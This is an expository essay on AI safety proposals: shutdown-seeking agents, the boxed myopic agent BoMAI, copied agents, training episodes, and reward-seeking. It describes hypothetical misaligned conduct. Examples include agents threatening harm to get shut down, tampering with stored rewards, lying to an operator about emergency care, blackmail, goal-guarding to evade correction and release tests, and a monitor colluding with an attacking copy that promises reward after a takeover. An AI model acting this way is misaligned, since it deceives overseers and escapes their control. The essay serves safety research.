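Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI system the single final goal of being shut down. Such an agent would give up resources to run for less time, so it is not neutral. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Vincent Conitzer made a similar proposal in March 2026. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls Martin and colleagues' self-terminating agent fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts down immediately instead of doing its job.

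Goldstein and Robinson answer by putting shutdown out of the agent's reach and offering it in return for work. The warehouse owner could lock the power switch in a cabinet and promise to open it once the agent has shipped ten crates. The agent then ships them because that is the quickest way to the switch. The lock also acts as a tripwire. If the designer fears that the agent will learn to hack, the cabinet can have an electronic lock that only a hacker could open, so an agent that learns to hack first uses the skill to switch itself off.

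They also expect shutdown to be a safer goal than most because an agent that has shut down cannot keep working on the goal or checking that it was reached. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips might go on counting them forever, since it could never be completely certain that it had made enough. But the training could still go wrong. An agent rewarded for pressing a shutdown button might come to value pressing the button itself, and disconnect it so that it could press it repeatedly.

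The main objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that an agent that badly wants its button pressed but can't reach it may do harm to make its programmers press it. The warehouse agent might find that setting fire to a pallet gets the power cut at step one, nine steps before it could earn the key. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is less serious than it looks, because people who notice an AI system trying to overpower them in order to shut down can simply let it shut down.

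This would limit the damage if the owner noticed in time. But it would also teach the agent that threats work, and an agent that can get its reward with a threat has no reason to ship crates. If the owner ignored threats, the agent would have a reason to do real damage. The proposal is therefore most convincing where the agent can do something alarming only by using the same ability that would let it reach the switch.

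Goldstein and Robinson distinguish between agents that want a temporary shutdown and agents that want a permanent one, and the two care about different things after shutdown. An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown, especially if it has a second goal such as making paperclips, might first set up defences so that nobody could disable it for good while it was off. An agent that wants to stay off permanently cares about the aftermath only insofar as someone might restart it. It would let the basement flood, and might flood it deliberately if that would ruin the computer. Goldstein and Robinson mention a more extreme case, in which an agent that regards every copy of itself as itself tries to destroy the world to be sure that none survives. An agent whose goal was to shut down once, with no condition on what follows, would have no motive to prevent a restart, because it would have achieved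 its goal as soon as the power went off.

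## The argument that a short horizon removes the motive for lasting power

An agent that counts only the reward in its current episode has no reason to seek power that it could use only after the episode ends. This approach to safety relies on the agent's indifference to what happens afterward, while utility indifference and POST make an agent safer by changing how it values its own running time.

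Power here means a position that makes almost any goal easier to achieve. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, which Steve Omohundro put forward in 2008, agents with very different goals will tend to seek power. Suppose the warehouse agent maximises reward, earns 0.8 per step for honest work, and expects to run for a million steps. If it could seize control of its reward early and receive 1 at every step, it would gain almost 200,000 more reward. But if it counts only the reward from the first ten steps, and wouldn't gain control until step twelve, the same plan would bring it no extra reward.

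Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, turn this idea into a full design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It is myopic only in that it plans ahead within each episode but not beyond it. They assume that the agent chooses actions only for reward in the current episode. Nothing it does to the outside world can change that reward before it is fixed, and the agent believes this. It therefore sees no use in affecting the outside world in any particular way, including by gaining power there.

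A short horizon guarantees only one of the argument's premises, that the agent gives no weight to what happens after the episode. An agent with an internet connection could affect the outside world at step two and collect the benefit at step nine, so the argument does not cover agents that can take control within one episode. Cohen and colleagues support the other premises with a physical barrier and a special way for the agent to form beliefs.

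### A room that ends the episode before it opens

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Suppose the warehouse owner is the operator and asks the agent for advice. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the owner types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts ten steps. If the owner presses the button for the door after step four, the computer records an empty reply and a reward of 0 for each of the remaining six steps before the door unlocks. The next episode starts when someone comes back and the door locks again.

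The agent's advice can reach the outside world only through the owner, and by the time he leaves, all ten rewards are fixed. The advice may still affect later episodes. If he follows a bad plan and loses half his stock, he may come back in a worse mood and give lower rewards. The agent ignores this because its objective stops at step ten, so the argument works even if the episodes are not independent. (Whether a trained system's objective would stop there is a separate question.)

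The room has to stay sealed even if the agent persuades the operator to signal to someone outside. Cohen and colleagues describe a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, another near-vacuum and a second concrete shell, all inside a cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They think a nation or a large company could afford this, and argue that it would keep the amount of information that escapes below a chosen limit.

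Cohen and colleagues include an operator in the room because some tasks, such as proposing a research agenda, need a human to judge the result. The operator is not a safety measure, and an automatic scorer could replace them for simpler tasks.

### A mentor who explores for the agent

To find out what earns reward, a learning agent must sometimes try actions whose results it cannot predict. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), the forum post that introduced the design, Cohen explained why he did not leave this to the agent's own curiosity. A sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone, in case that turned out to be "a weird cheat code". BoMAI instead hands some whole episodes to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator and chooses the actions while the agent learns from the results. The chance that the mentor runs episode $i$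 is

$$\min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \mathrm{IG}_i\}$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is how much the agent expects to learn from that episode if the mentor runs it, and $\eta$ is a constant that the designer sets.

The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its chance of calling the mentor falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these chances have a finite expected sum. For example, a chance of $1/i$ in episode $i$ would meet this condition, and the mentor would then run about seven of the first thousand episodes. They also prove that, in the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would. Both results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The set of hypotheses this requires is so large that nobody could run the program.

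### Rewards stored in silicon

The premise that the rewards are fixed when the door opens can fail, because somebody could later alter the computer memory that stores the owner's ratings. Cohen and colleagues point out that an advanced agent might consider tricking the operator into starting an outside process that eventually changes the relevant memory cells.

Suppose honest advice earns 0.8 at each of ten steps. At step ten, the agent could instead persuade the owner to install a "repair tool" the next day. The tool would overwrite all ten ratings with 1s. The owner finds the message odd and rates it 0. Honest advice is worth 8 and the trick is worth 7.2 if the agent thinks its reward is the number the owner types, but the trick is worth 10 if the agent thinks its reward is the number the memory ends up holding.

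Nobody has altered the memory before, so both hypotheses fit every past episode perfectly, and more episodes without tampering won't distinguish them. An agent whose objective ends at step ten could therefore still try to influence what happens afterwards, because it might believe that later events determine what its ten rewards were. Although the objective specifies which rewards count, the agent relies on its own beliefs about which events in the world those rewards are. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee reassuring behaviour.

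They try to close the gap by adjusting how much weight each hypothesis has at the start. In BoMAI, as in AIXI, a hypothesis is a program that predicts percepts. During an episode, the program can use only a memory of $\ell$ cells. Between episodes it can use an unlimited memory, but it cannot output any rewards. Its initial weight is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1, so every additional cell multiplies the weight by $\beta$.

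If the reward is the number the owner types, the program needs to simulate only the room during the episode. It can put off simulating the outside world until the door opens, when it can use the unlimited memory. If the reward depends on tomorrow's repair tool, the program must compute what the owner will do after he leaves before it can output the rewards, so it has to fit a simulation of part of the outside world into its $\ell$ cells. Suppose that takes ten more cells and the programs are otherwise alike. The repair-tool program then starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight at $\beta = 1/2$, and one ten-billionth of it at $\beta = 1/10$. This ratio stays the same as long as both predict the agent's experience equally well. Unlike AIXI, which averages over all the programs, BoMAI plans with only the most probable one, so it would ignore the repair tool completely.

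*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extends the penalty to a program's number of internal states. Without this change, a program could avoid the penalty by storing information in its states, since doubling their number gives it as much room as one more memory cell.

### What the theorem proves and what it assumes

Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if the quantity it treats as reward does not depend on anything in the outside world that the agent's actions in the same episode have affected. The typed rating passes this test and the altered memory fails it. Their main safety result, the theorem of eventual benignity, is

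$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} \Pr\left[\text{from some episode on, BoMAI plans only with benign hypotheses}\right] = 1$$

For any probability short of certainty, then, the designer can choose a $\beta$ small enough to reach it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the hypothesis BoMAI chooses eventually predicts the results of BoMAI's behaviour almost perfectly. They also prove that, if $\beta$ is small, this hypothesis very probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate program for the true environment. They then assume that any hypothesis that is accurate but not benign needs more memory than that program. Under this assumption, BoMAI's hypothesis must be benign, because it is accurate and doesn't use more memory than the program.

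The step from accuracy to safety depends entirely on that last premise, the Space Requirements Assumption. The intuition behind it is that simulating a room and some of its surroundings takes more memory than simulating the room alone. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in OpenAI Gym, a public set of simulated tasks for learning agents. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median and compared the width of its widest layer with the number of variables describing the task. The widths ran from 8 to 24 for tasks with two to four variables, and were 400 and 1,600 for the two tasks with 24 variables.

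The trend fits the assumption, but the two largest tasks were the same size and their results differed fourfold. The tasks were also separate, whereas the assumption compares an environment with a larger one that contains it. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing that comparison next, and they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter".

Commenters on the forum post objected to an earlier version of the assumption, which concerned computing time instead of memory, and several of their points also apply to the version about memory. One noted that simulating the owner's life outside the room might help to predict how he will rate an answer. An accurate program might then simulate part of the outside world anyway, and would need little extra to let that part affect the reward. Cohen accepted that some of this simulation could be useful, but his argument required only that a program could predict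 the ratings with less computation if it didn't simulate all of the owner's outside life.

Wei Dai won the largest of the prizes Cohen had offered with a comment suggesting that the simplest accurate program might contain a simulated intelligence with goals of its own. This intelligence would predict correctly until the agent relied on it, then use its predictions to influence our world. Rohin Shah described a version that would be harder to detect. His program reports the true reward for every action the mentor might take and for the action it steers the agent toward, but reports zero for many others. Neither BoMAI nor the mentor takes those other actions, so BoMAI never gets evidence that the zeros are false.

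Cohen replied that a program would need extra computation to choose actions for their effects outside the room, and that the prior penalised this. But the published prior penalises only the memory a program uses during an episode, so a scheming program might be able to plan between episodes without penalty. It is unclear whether the intuition about rooms and surroundings, or even the definition of a benign hypothesis, rules this out.

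### Before the limit

The theorem's guarantee holds only "from some episode on", which could mean the tenth episode or the ten-billionth, and nothing is proved about earlier episodes. The safety setting also slows learning. If the true program needs twenty more cells than a crude one, the evidence has to favour it by about a million to one at $\beta = 1/2$ before BoMAI adopts it, and by $10^{20}$ to one at $\beta = 1/10$.

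In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked why a theorem about the limit needed a mechanism for dealing with memory. A false hypothesis loses probability whenever one of its predictions fails. An agent could therefore act on a false belief about its stored rewards only a finite number of times, so a limit theorem would hold without one, even if the agent tried the repair-tool trick a thousand times before giving up.

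Cohen replied that he had wanted a proof that did not depend on dangerous trial and error. An agent that never tries the trick never tests its belief about it, so the design has to produce the right belief without a test. Christiano thought the intuitive goal was still stronger than the theorem and other mechanisms similar to memory could cause trouble along the way. He also noted an implicit assumption that nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time.

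Christiano's criticism also applies to the published theorem. The memory penalty usefully gives BoMAI a reason to disbelieve in the repair tool without trying it, but only once BoMAI's hypotheses are accurate enough. The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, so the guarantee would no longer apply if the agent succeeded with the trick early on.

For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will soon learn from experience that it gets no more reward once the door opens, which the mentor can demonstrate repeatedly. They expect this to happen well before the agent knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible for plans that depend on collecting reward after the door opens. It is weaker against the repair tool, because the hypothesis that memory determines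 reward also predicts every zero reward the agent has seen so far.

Cohen also considered letting the mentor run all the early episodes. That could eliminate some dangerous hypotheses before the agent took control, but the agent's predictions about its own choices might still be inaccurate for a period afterwards. He could not think of a hypothesis that was both dangerous and likely to win during that period, but he gave this little weight because it had taken him months to notice the problem with memory.

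### A stake in keeping the door shut

BoMAI ignores what happens after the door opens, but its total reward depends on when the door opens. If $j$ steps remain and the owner would give a reward of $r$ at each, the agent loses $jr$ when he leaves early. Dai pointed out that this could distort its advice. Suppose the owner describes some symptoms at step two and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If the agent truthfully says yes, the owner may rate the answer 1 and leave, and the agent gets 0 for the other eight steps. If it says no, it can keep collecting rewards until step ten. It prefers to lie whenever it expects more than 1 in total from lying. The owner's illness gets worse after the agent's last reward, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

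Cohen accepted the example as a limit on the tasks BoMAI can do. The operator has to be able to judge success and reward it without leaving the room. The operator can do this when the task is to give an answer that sounds plausible to them, but often can't when the task is to give the true answer.

The zero itself is not essential to the argument about power. The computer could record some other fixed reward $c$ for each remaining step, and nothing outside the room could change that either. An early exit would then cost the agent

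$$j(r - c)$$

With $r = 0.8$, setting $c$ to 0.8 removes the agent's incentive to affect whether the owner leaves. But $r$ varies with the owner's mood and the difficulty of the question, and whenever it fell below $c$, the agent would have a reason to drive him out. A fixed reward for pressing the stop button has the same problem. A reward of 0 at least ensures that the agent never gains by getting the owner to leave.

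Dai proposed that the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode, and Cohen agreed that entering it could end the episode. The agent would then have no reason to keep the operator there once he had entered the reward. Until then, it would still have a reason not to send him to hospital, because he might leave without entering one.

The door is one instance of a wider problem. Cohen and colleagues say that any power BoMAI seeks is confined to the box, but the operator is in the box too. Dai asked whether the agent would manipulate the operator's mind into giving the maximum reward if it could, and Cohen agreed that it would. His original post called the agent "benign", but he later changed the title to say "unambitious" because that was what he had formally shown. Dai also worried that the ideas the agent used to win over an operator might spread after the operator left. The agent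 would not try to prevent a catastrophe that arose this way, but Cohen thought one unlikely because the agent would not be trying to cause it.

Cohen and colleagues think they could correct ordinary deception by trial and error, because a deceptive answer from an unambitious agent is not in itself a catastrophe. If an answer was wrong, a better-informed team could ask for the strongest argument against the next one. Christiano objected that such a system would still produce answers that look good to a human, and that its users would fall behind people whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions.

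Cohen and colleagues propose two variants to address the problem of convincing but wrong answers. In the first, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The second replaces the operator's rating with a test of how well the agent has informed him. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and states his probability $c$ that it will happen. The agent's score is $\log c$ if the event happens and $\log(1-c)$ if it does not, so the agent scores highest when the operator is confident and right.

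Unlike BoMAI's ordinary reward, this score depends on events after the episode. To stop the agent from trying to bring those events about, the designers make it predict them as though its actions had no effect on them. This assumption is not quite true, since the owner might repair the warehouse roof if the agent convinces him it will collapse. But the assumption removes the agent's motive to cause a collapse, even though its score depends on whether the roof falls in.

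### Threats the agent has no reason to withdraw

Cohen and colleagues regard blackmail as a more serious concern than deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gave it high rewards. After setting up the threat, BoMAI would have no incentive to disable it, because the damage would come after its last reward, so even an operator who gave it only perfect ratings could not count on it to prevent the damage.

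They give two reasons for thinking that this is not extremely dangerous. First, the agent can affect the outside world only by getting the operator to act for it, knowingly or unknowingly, after he leaves. The operator can therefore defeat the threat by doing nothing in the outside world, which makes it hard for the agent to threaten him credibly. Second, an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible thing for the agent to threaten.

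Doing nothing protects the owner only if he recognises the threat and the danger does not exist yet. It also means forgoing the usable advice that the room is meant to produce. Suppose that last week the agent designed a boiler for the warehouse and the owner built it. The design has an unintended fault. The agent had no reason to plant one, because its rewards for that episode could not depend on what the boiler did later. If it notices the fault this week, it can demand perfect ratings in return for the repair instructions, and an owner who does nothing is left with a boiler that may explode. The agent did not have to seek lasting power to gain this leverage, which comes from advice it has already given and from its indifference to a boiler the owner cares about.

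## Where an agent's own future ends

The warehouse agent ignores the flood because the flood comes after its last percept. The arguments that such an agent is safe or reckless both assume that its last percept can be identified. With software this can be unclear, because an owner can pause a program, copy it, restore it from a backup or retrain it. With trained systems, the ten steps that a designer calls an episode may also differ from the period whose rewards shape the system, and the system may come to value something that lasts longer.

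### Paused, moved and copied agents

A pause is the simplest case. Hutter numbers the agent's steps but doesn't time them, so if the owner freezes the computer for a month after step four and then restarts it, the fifth percept still follows the fourth and the agent's sum of rewards stays the same. The agent has ended only if the owner never restarts it.

Copying is harder, because several different percepts can then follow the same history. *The Multi-slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) extends AIXI to this case. Each agent occupies a numbered slot, a piece of hardware. At every step, the agents act, then the environment copies some programs and deletes others, and each remaining agent receives an observation that contains its reward. The agents cannot see their slot numbers and don't interact.

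Orseau points out that an agent's future has no single obvious definition when the agent can be copied. The agent could count the percepts of all its copies, only those of the first copy, or only those that arrive in a certain slot. His companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, compares two main types of agent. A "contentist" identifies with its program and counts the rewards of all its copies, while a "locationist" identifies with a slot and counts only the rewards that arrive there, much as someone might care about the balance of one bank account.

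Both agents can stay where they are for a reward of $R'$ or move to another slot for a reward of $R$. The contentist moves whenever $R$ is larger than $R'$. The locationist agrees with the contentist about what will happen but treats the move as its own death. It therefore values everything after the move at zero and stays whenever $R'$ is above zero, however large $R$ is.

In a second experiment, the machine first makes a copy in the new slot and deletes the original one step later. The copy receives $R$ and the original receives 0. Orseau's contentist gives equal weight to each copy at the next step. (It needs some weighting of this kind, since the number of copies could otherwise grow faster than discounting shrinks their rewards.) If $V$ is the value of using the machine at every opportunity, then

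$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}(R + \gamma V) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{R}{2-\gamma}$$

Staying put forever is worth $R'/(1-\gamma)$, so the contentist uses the machine only if

$$R > \frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,R'$$

$R$ must exceed $11R'$ when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $101R'$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. The outcome is the same as in a simple move, with one program in the new slot, but the original program, which will not survive, gets half the weight for one step.

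In both experiments, ordinary AIXI with enough experience takes whichever action has brought more reward. It never expects to be the copy that the machine deletes, because every record of past copying belongs to a survivor. Martin and colleagues found the same selection effect in agents that survive danger. Orseau also considers a locationist that has to learn how the slots work. He proves that if staying and moving bring equal rewards, and this agent is forced to follow a fixed pattern for long enough, it will follow the pattern forever. It assumes that it has always been in the slot it cares about, so any change of habit might take it out of that slot.

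Orseau does not discuss backups, but the contentist's rule extends to them. Suppose the owner saves the warehouse agent after step four, lets it run to step seven, deletes it and restarts the saved version, which runs to step ten. At step four the agent has two futures, one with three more crates and one, after the restart, with six. At step seven it has no future, because no later program, including the restored version, will remember its last three percepts.

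Retraining is even less clear, because Orseau's environment copies programs but never rewrites them. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had already considered agents that the environment computes and can modify. If the owner adjusts some of the numbers in the agent's program overnight, the sum of rewards doesn't determine whether the program that runs the next morning is the same agent. A designer has to specify whether to count the rewards of the exact original program, of its modified descendants, or of anything that runs on the same computer.

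The point at which an agent's own future ends determines which harms it ignores. Suppose the owner will move the program to a second warehouse after step four, and a valve there will burst at step six and stop all shipping. A contentist would give up a crate now to have that valve sealed, and a locationist would not. Both give zero weight to anything after their own future ends, but the locationist's future ends at the move, while the contentist's continues in the second warehouse.

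### The episode that training rewards

People who train an agent usually pick a natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, and call it an episode. Joseph Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of a 2023 report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training. He distinguishes it from the incentivized episode, the period after an action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, and may be much shorter, because nothing that happens after July can affect the training.

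Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that each day can either take a reward of 1 or give the next day's agent a reward of 10. Suppose its trainers call each day an episode. Simple policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when reward follows it. If they credit each action only with that day's reward, they train the agent to take the 1, even though always giving would earn far more over the whole run.

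Other training methods do make such connections. A language model learns to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but as Carlsmith understands it, the standard architecture also gives the model an incentive to do computations that help with later tokens. Treating each token as an episode would therefore underestimate how far ahead training pushes the model to look. Choosing among trained agents can have a similar effect. Carlsmith imagines training 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeping the one that does best in the final game. If agents could improve their chances in the last game by sacrificing earlier ones, this selection would favour those that did.

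### Myopic learners that helped their future selves

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this happening in small experiments. Their paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change the data they will later receive, as a news recommender does when its choices alter what readers like. The paper calls an incentive hidden when it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't.

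In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. Permanent cooperation therefore earns more per step (0) than permanent defection (−1/2). The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent counted only its current reward and should have defected.

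A plain policy-gradient learner almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same, but learners in large populations often cooperated. More frequent replacement also made cooperation more common.

The learners cooperate partly because the replacement procedure works over a longer period than each learner does, so it can favour learners whose earlier cooperation has benefited them. But cooperation also appeared when the procedure compared the learners after every step. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it is receiving the benefit when the procedure ranks it.

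A similar correlation affected Q-learning, even when no learners were replaced. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. Because the agent usually repeats its last action, it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. Its estimates for the two actions can therefore stay almost equal, although defecting is always better at the current step. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Carlsmith reprints another five runs from the same paper, in which two agents did so.

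Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected what its users liked and whether they came back. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained this way caused larger changes only once accuracy passed 60 per cent, which suggests that only fairly strong learners exploited their influence on users.

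As a remedy, the researchers tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the plain learners, though it still reached 20 per cent in small populations with frequent replacement. The remedy did not work well in the news simulation.

These experiments show that a training procedure can produce behaviour that serves later steps even when the stated objective ignores them. They do not show that a learner came to value later rewards. In the policy-gradient tests, the agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting, so it could not represent a plan. The result matters for safety arguments that rely on a short horizon. Cohen and colleagues make such an argument for their boxed agent, but they can simply stipulate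 its objective, which a trainer cannot do.

### How a goal can outlast the episode

A trainer may correctly identify the incentivized episode and still end up with a system that cares about what happens after it. Carlsmith compares this with evolution. Some people care about events a trillion years away, even though evolution has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected for that concern.

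Carlsmith describes three ways this could happen in a model trained to collect gold coins. First, it might learn early on to want as many coins as possible over all time, because until it knows about other episodes, that goal works as well as wanting coins in the current one. Second, it might form a long-term goal later, after it understands that it is in training. In both cases, it could then realise that scoring well now protects its goal from modification. Third, training might extend the model's goal beyond the current episode because a model with a long-term goal would try to score well.

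The main reason to expect such goals is that goals usually have no time limit. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may still have the goal of solving it after the five minutes are up. Carlsmith adds that a model may measure time in tokens or mouse clicks, while the incentivized episode is a period of calendar time. A model could take a minute or a month to make 100 clicks, so a goal limited to 100 clicks may still extend past the episode.

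However, training never directly rewards a model for caring about later events, and it penalises that concern whenever it lowers the model's current reward. If the maths model used its five minutes to write an appeal asking someone to solve the problem within the next century, it would get a low score. Trainers can also test for long-term goals by offering the model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and penalising it when it accepts. This works best before the model understands its situation, because afterwards a model with a long-term goal might refuse the offer in order to keep that goal.

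Carlsmith is less sure about the third route, because training improves a model through many tiny changes, each of which has to raise the reward. He doubts that a tiny change to a man's brain could turn his wish to spend time with his family into a concern for the distant future. But he does not rule it out, since models have so many parameters that intuitions about them are unreliable.

Longer episodes probably raise somewhat the risk that a model will care about what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith suggests that a model trained on month-long episodes will be more used to reasoning about distant consequences, although the training still puts no direct pressure on it to care about anything after the month. Companies may also want models to have long-term goals. A firm that wants a model to maximise next year's profit cannot wait a year to score each attempt, so it might reward actions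 that look likely to raise that profit. The model could learn to care about profit beyond the episode, or only about the firm's assessment of its work.

### Whether trained systems value reward

The theory so far defines the agent as one that values reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects that a trained system need not value reward or even represent it, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A warehouse agent rewarded for shipping crates might come to value shipped crates, and these could include crates that leave the building after its own shutdown. Its training would therefore not guarantee that it is indifferent to what happens after shutdown.

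*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about this dispute, reports a reply in which the writer Gwern argues that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The two positions are partly compatible, because a program that plans by adding up predicted rewards, as AIXI does, is built to aim at reward, while a policy that training has only adjusted in response to reward may aim at something else. One agent that always found its coin at the right-hand end of a level learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

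Recent measurements suggest that some language models do pay attention to what earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. One copy read that the grader, which scores a model's answers, preferred one coding style and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then measured

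$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model uses style $f$, $G_f$ means that it has read that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that it has read that the developer prefers the opposite. Setting the grader against the developer matters because a model that merely assumed everyone wanted $f$, or had just read a lot about it, might also use $f$ more often.

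The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points in a training run without safety training. The gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed much flatter and near zero. The same method, applied to honesty, showed that a late version of the model was much more likely than an early one to let its beliefs about the grader decide whether it broke a promise or falsified a log.

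Højmark and colleagues also tested their measure on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Its gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a weaker exploiter built on Kimi K2.5. In a separate check, the researchers trained three models to please the user, the grader or the leadership, and used the measure to correctly identify whom each favoured on short programming tasks.

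Turner's objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that reward is the goal, but it doesn't show that trained systems ignore reward. The measurements don't distinguish a model that pleases its grader for the sake of reward itself from one that does so to protect some other goal from modification. They also don't show whether a model cares only about its present score or also about the scores of later copies.

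### On-episode and beyond-episode reward-seekers

An on-episode reward-seeker fits the theory of indifference fairly well, because it seeks reward only in the current episode. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also seeks reward for later episodes or for other copies, such as every copy with the same weights. This resembles the difference between Orseau's agents, since it depends on whose rewards the system counts as its own.

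Even the current episode can have unclear boundaries. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay, defines it as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. If a model finishes a task and then receives a separate reward for checking its work, the check is a new episode even though it appears in the same transcript. Several transcripts that share one reward are a single episode. If a system treated its whole deployment as one episode, it could have time to seize control of its reward and still benefit. Carlsmith makes the same point about a month-long episode, in which a reward-seeker would have reason to support any such attempt that would bring it reward within the month.

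In 2026, writers on the forum LessWrong set out the case for each kind of reward-seeker. Most of the text that language models learn from refers to an AI system by a single name, as though all its copies were one individual, and companies train their models to have a consistent character. A model that starts to want reward might therefore want it for all its copies. If training episodes never affect one another, such a model may never have a chance to sacrifice its present reward for another copy, so training would not correct this preference.

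When episodes interact, training favours on-episode reward-seekers over beyond-episode ones. Suppose a model cheats on a task, and trainers then reward it in a separate episode for honestly reporting what it did. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might hide the cheating so that later copies could use the same trick, and would score lower as a result. When several copies work on the same software and each earns its own score, helping another copy also lowers the helper's reward. Both kinds of reward-seeker want reward and differ only in whose reward they count, so a small change to the model may be enough to turn one into the other.

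But a beyond-episode reward-seeker that understands its training could avoid correction by acting as though it cared only about the current episode, which is known as goal-guarding. It would also try to pass the tests that decide which models a company releases. The writers thought models in the near future would find this too difficult to do very well. They tentatively gave on-episode reward-seekers a probability of 55 per cent, beyond-episode reward-seekers that guard their goals 25 per cent, and those that don't guard them 20 per cent. These figures are judgements about mechanisms that nobody has yet measured, and they compare only kinds of reward-seeker, so they don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

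Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that could detect indifference to what happens after an episode. Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in an isolated container. An on-episode reward-seeker should give itself the maximum reward even if it knows the developers will refuse to release it, because the release would come after the episode. A model that wants influence after release has a reason to behave well instead. The test works only if the model believes the offer, but it may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and penalise what it did.

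A system could also care about a unit smaller than an episode. Redwood Research describes a system that cares only about the return on its current action, meaning the discounted rewards that follow that action. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, every action has the same return as the whole episode. Systems that care about individual actions and systems that care about whole episodes then behave identically in training, though they might act differently if raising the return on one action lowered the return on others.

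### Rewards that somebody pays later

A system that aims only at reward for the current episode may still care about what happens afterwards if somebody can change that reward later. Suppose the warehouse owner has one copy of a model monitor another. The monitor receives a reward of 1 for reporting an attack and 0 for staying silent. Redwood Research suggests that the attacking copy could argue that, once it has taken over, it will reward the monitor for letting the attack through. If the monitor gives this promise a probability $q$ of coming true and the promised reward is $B$, it stays silent when

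$$qB > 1$$

A promise of 1,000 is enough to outweigh the certain 1 for reporting if $q$ is above one in a thousand. The monitor still counts only the reward for its current episode, but it predicts that the amount depends on who holds power later. The repair tool created the same problem for Cohen and colleagues. No promise could outweigh the certain 1 if the monitor gave no weight to reward beyond 1, but it is unclear whether a trained system would have such a limit.

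The monitor also has to consider whether the attacker would keep a promise to reward it. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after a stranded traveller who promises to pay a driver for a lift but will have no reason to pay after reaching town. Redwood Research discusses it for separate actions that might cooperate to take over, and the same reasoning applies to the monitor. Redwood notes that reinforcement learning should in theory favour agents that break such promises. But an attacker that controlled the reward system would give up almost nothing by keeping its promise, so a slight inclination to do so might be enough.

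Developers could make a promised reward harder to deliver by deleting the monitor's records, so that nobody could later use them to train that copy, but this blocks only one way of delivering it. Monitors might also be too short-sighted to act on such distant promises, though Redwood Research considers it unclear how much developers should worry. Redwood also warns, in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, that outsiders could make offers too. It would take little to satisfy many systems that want reward, so an adversary might influence one remotely without breaking into the company that runs it.

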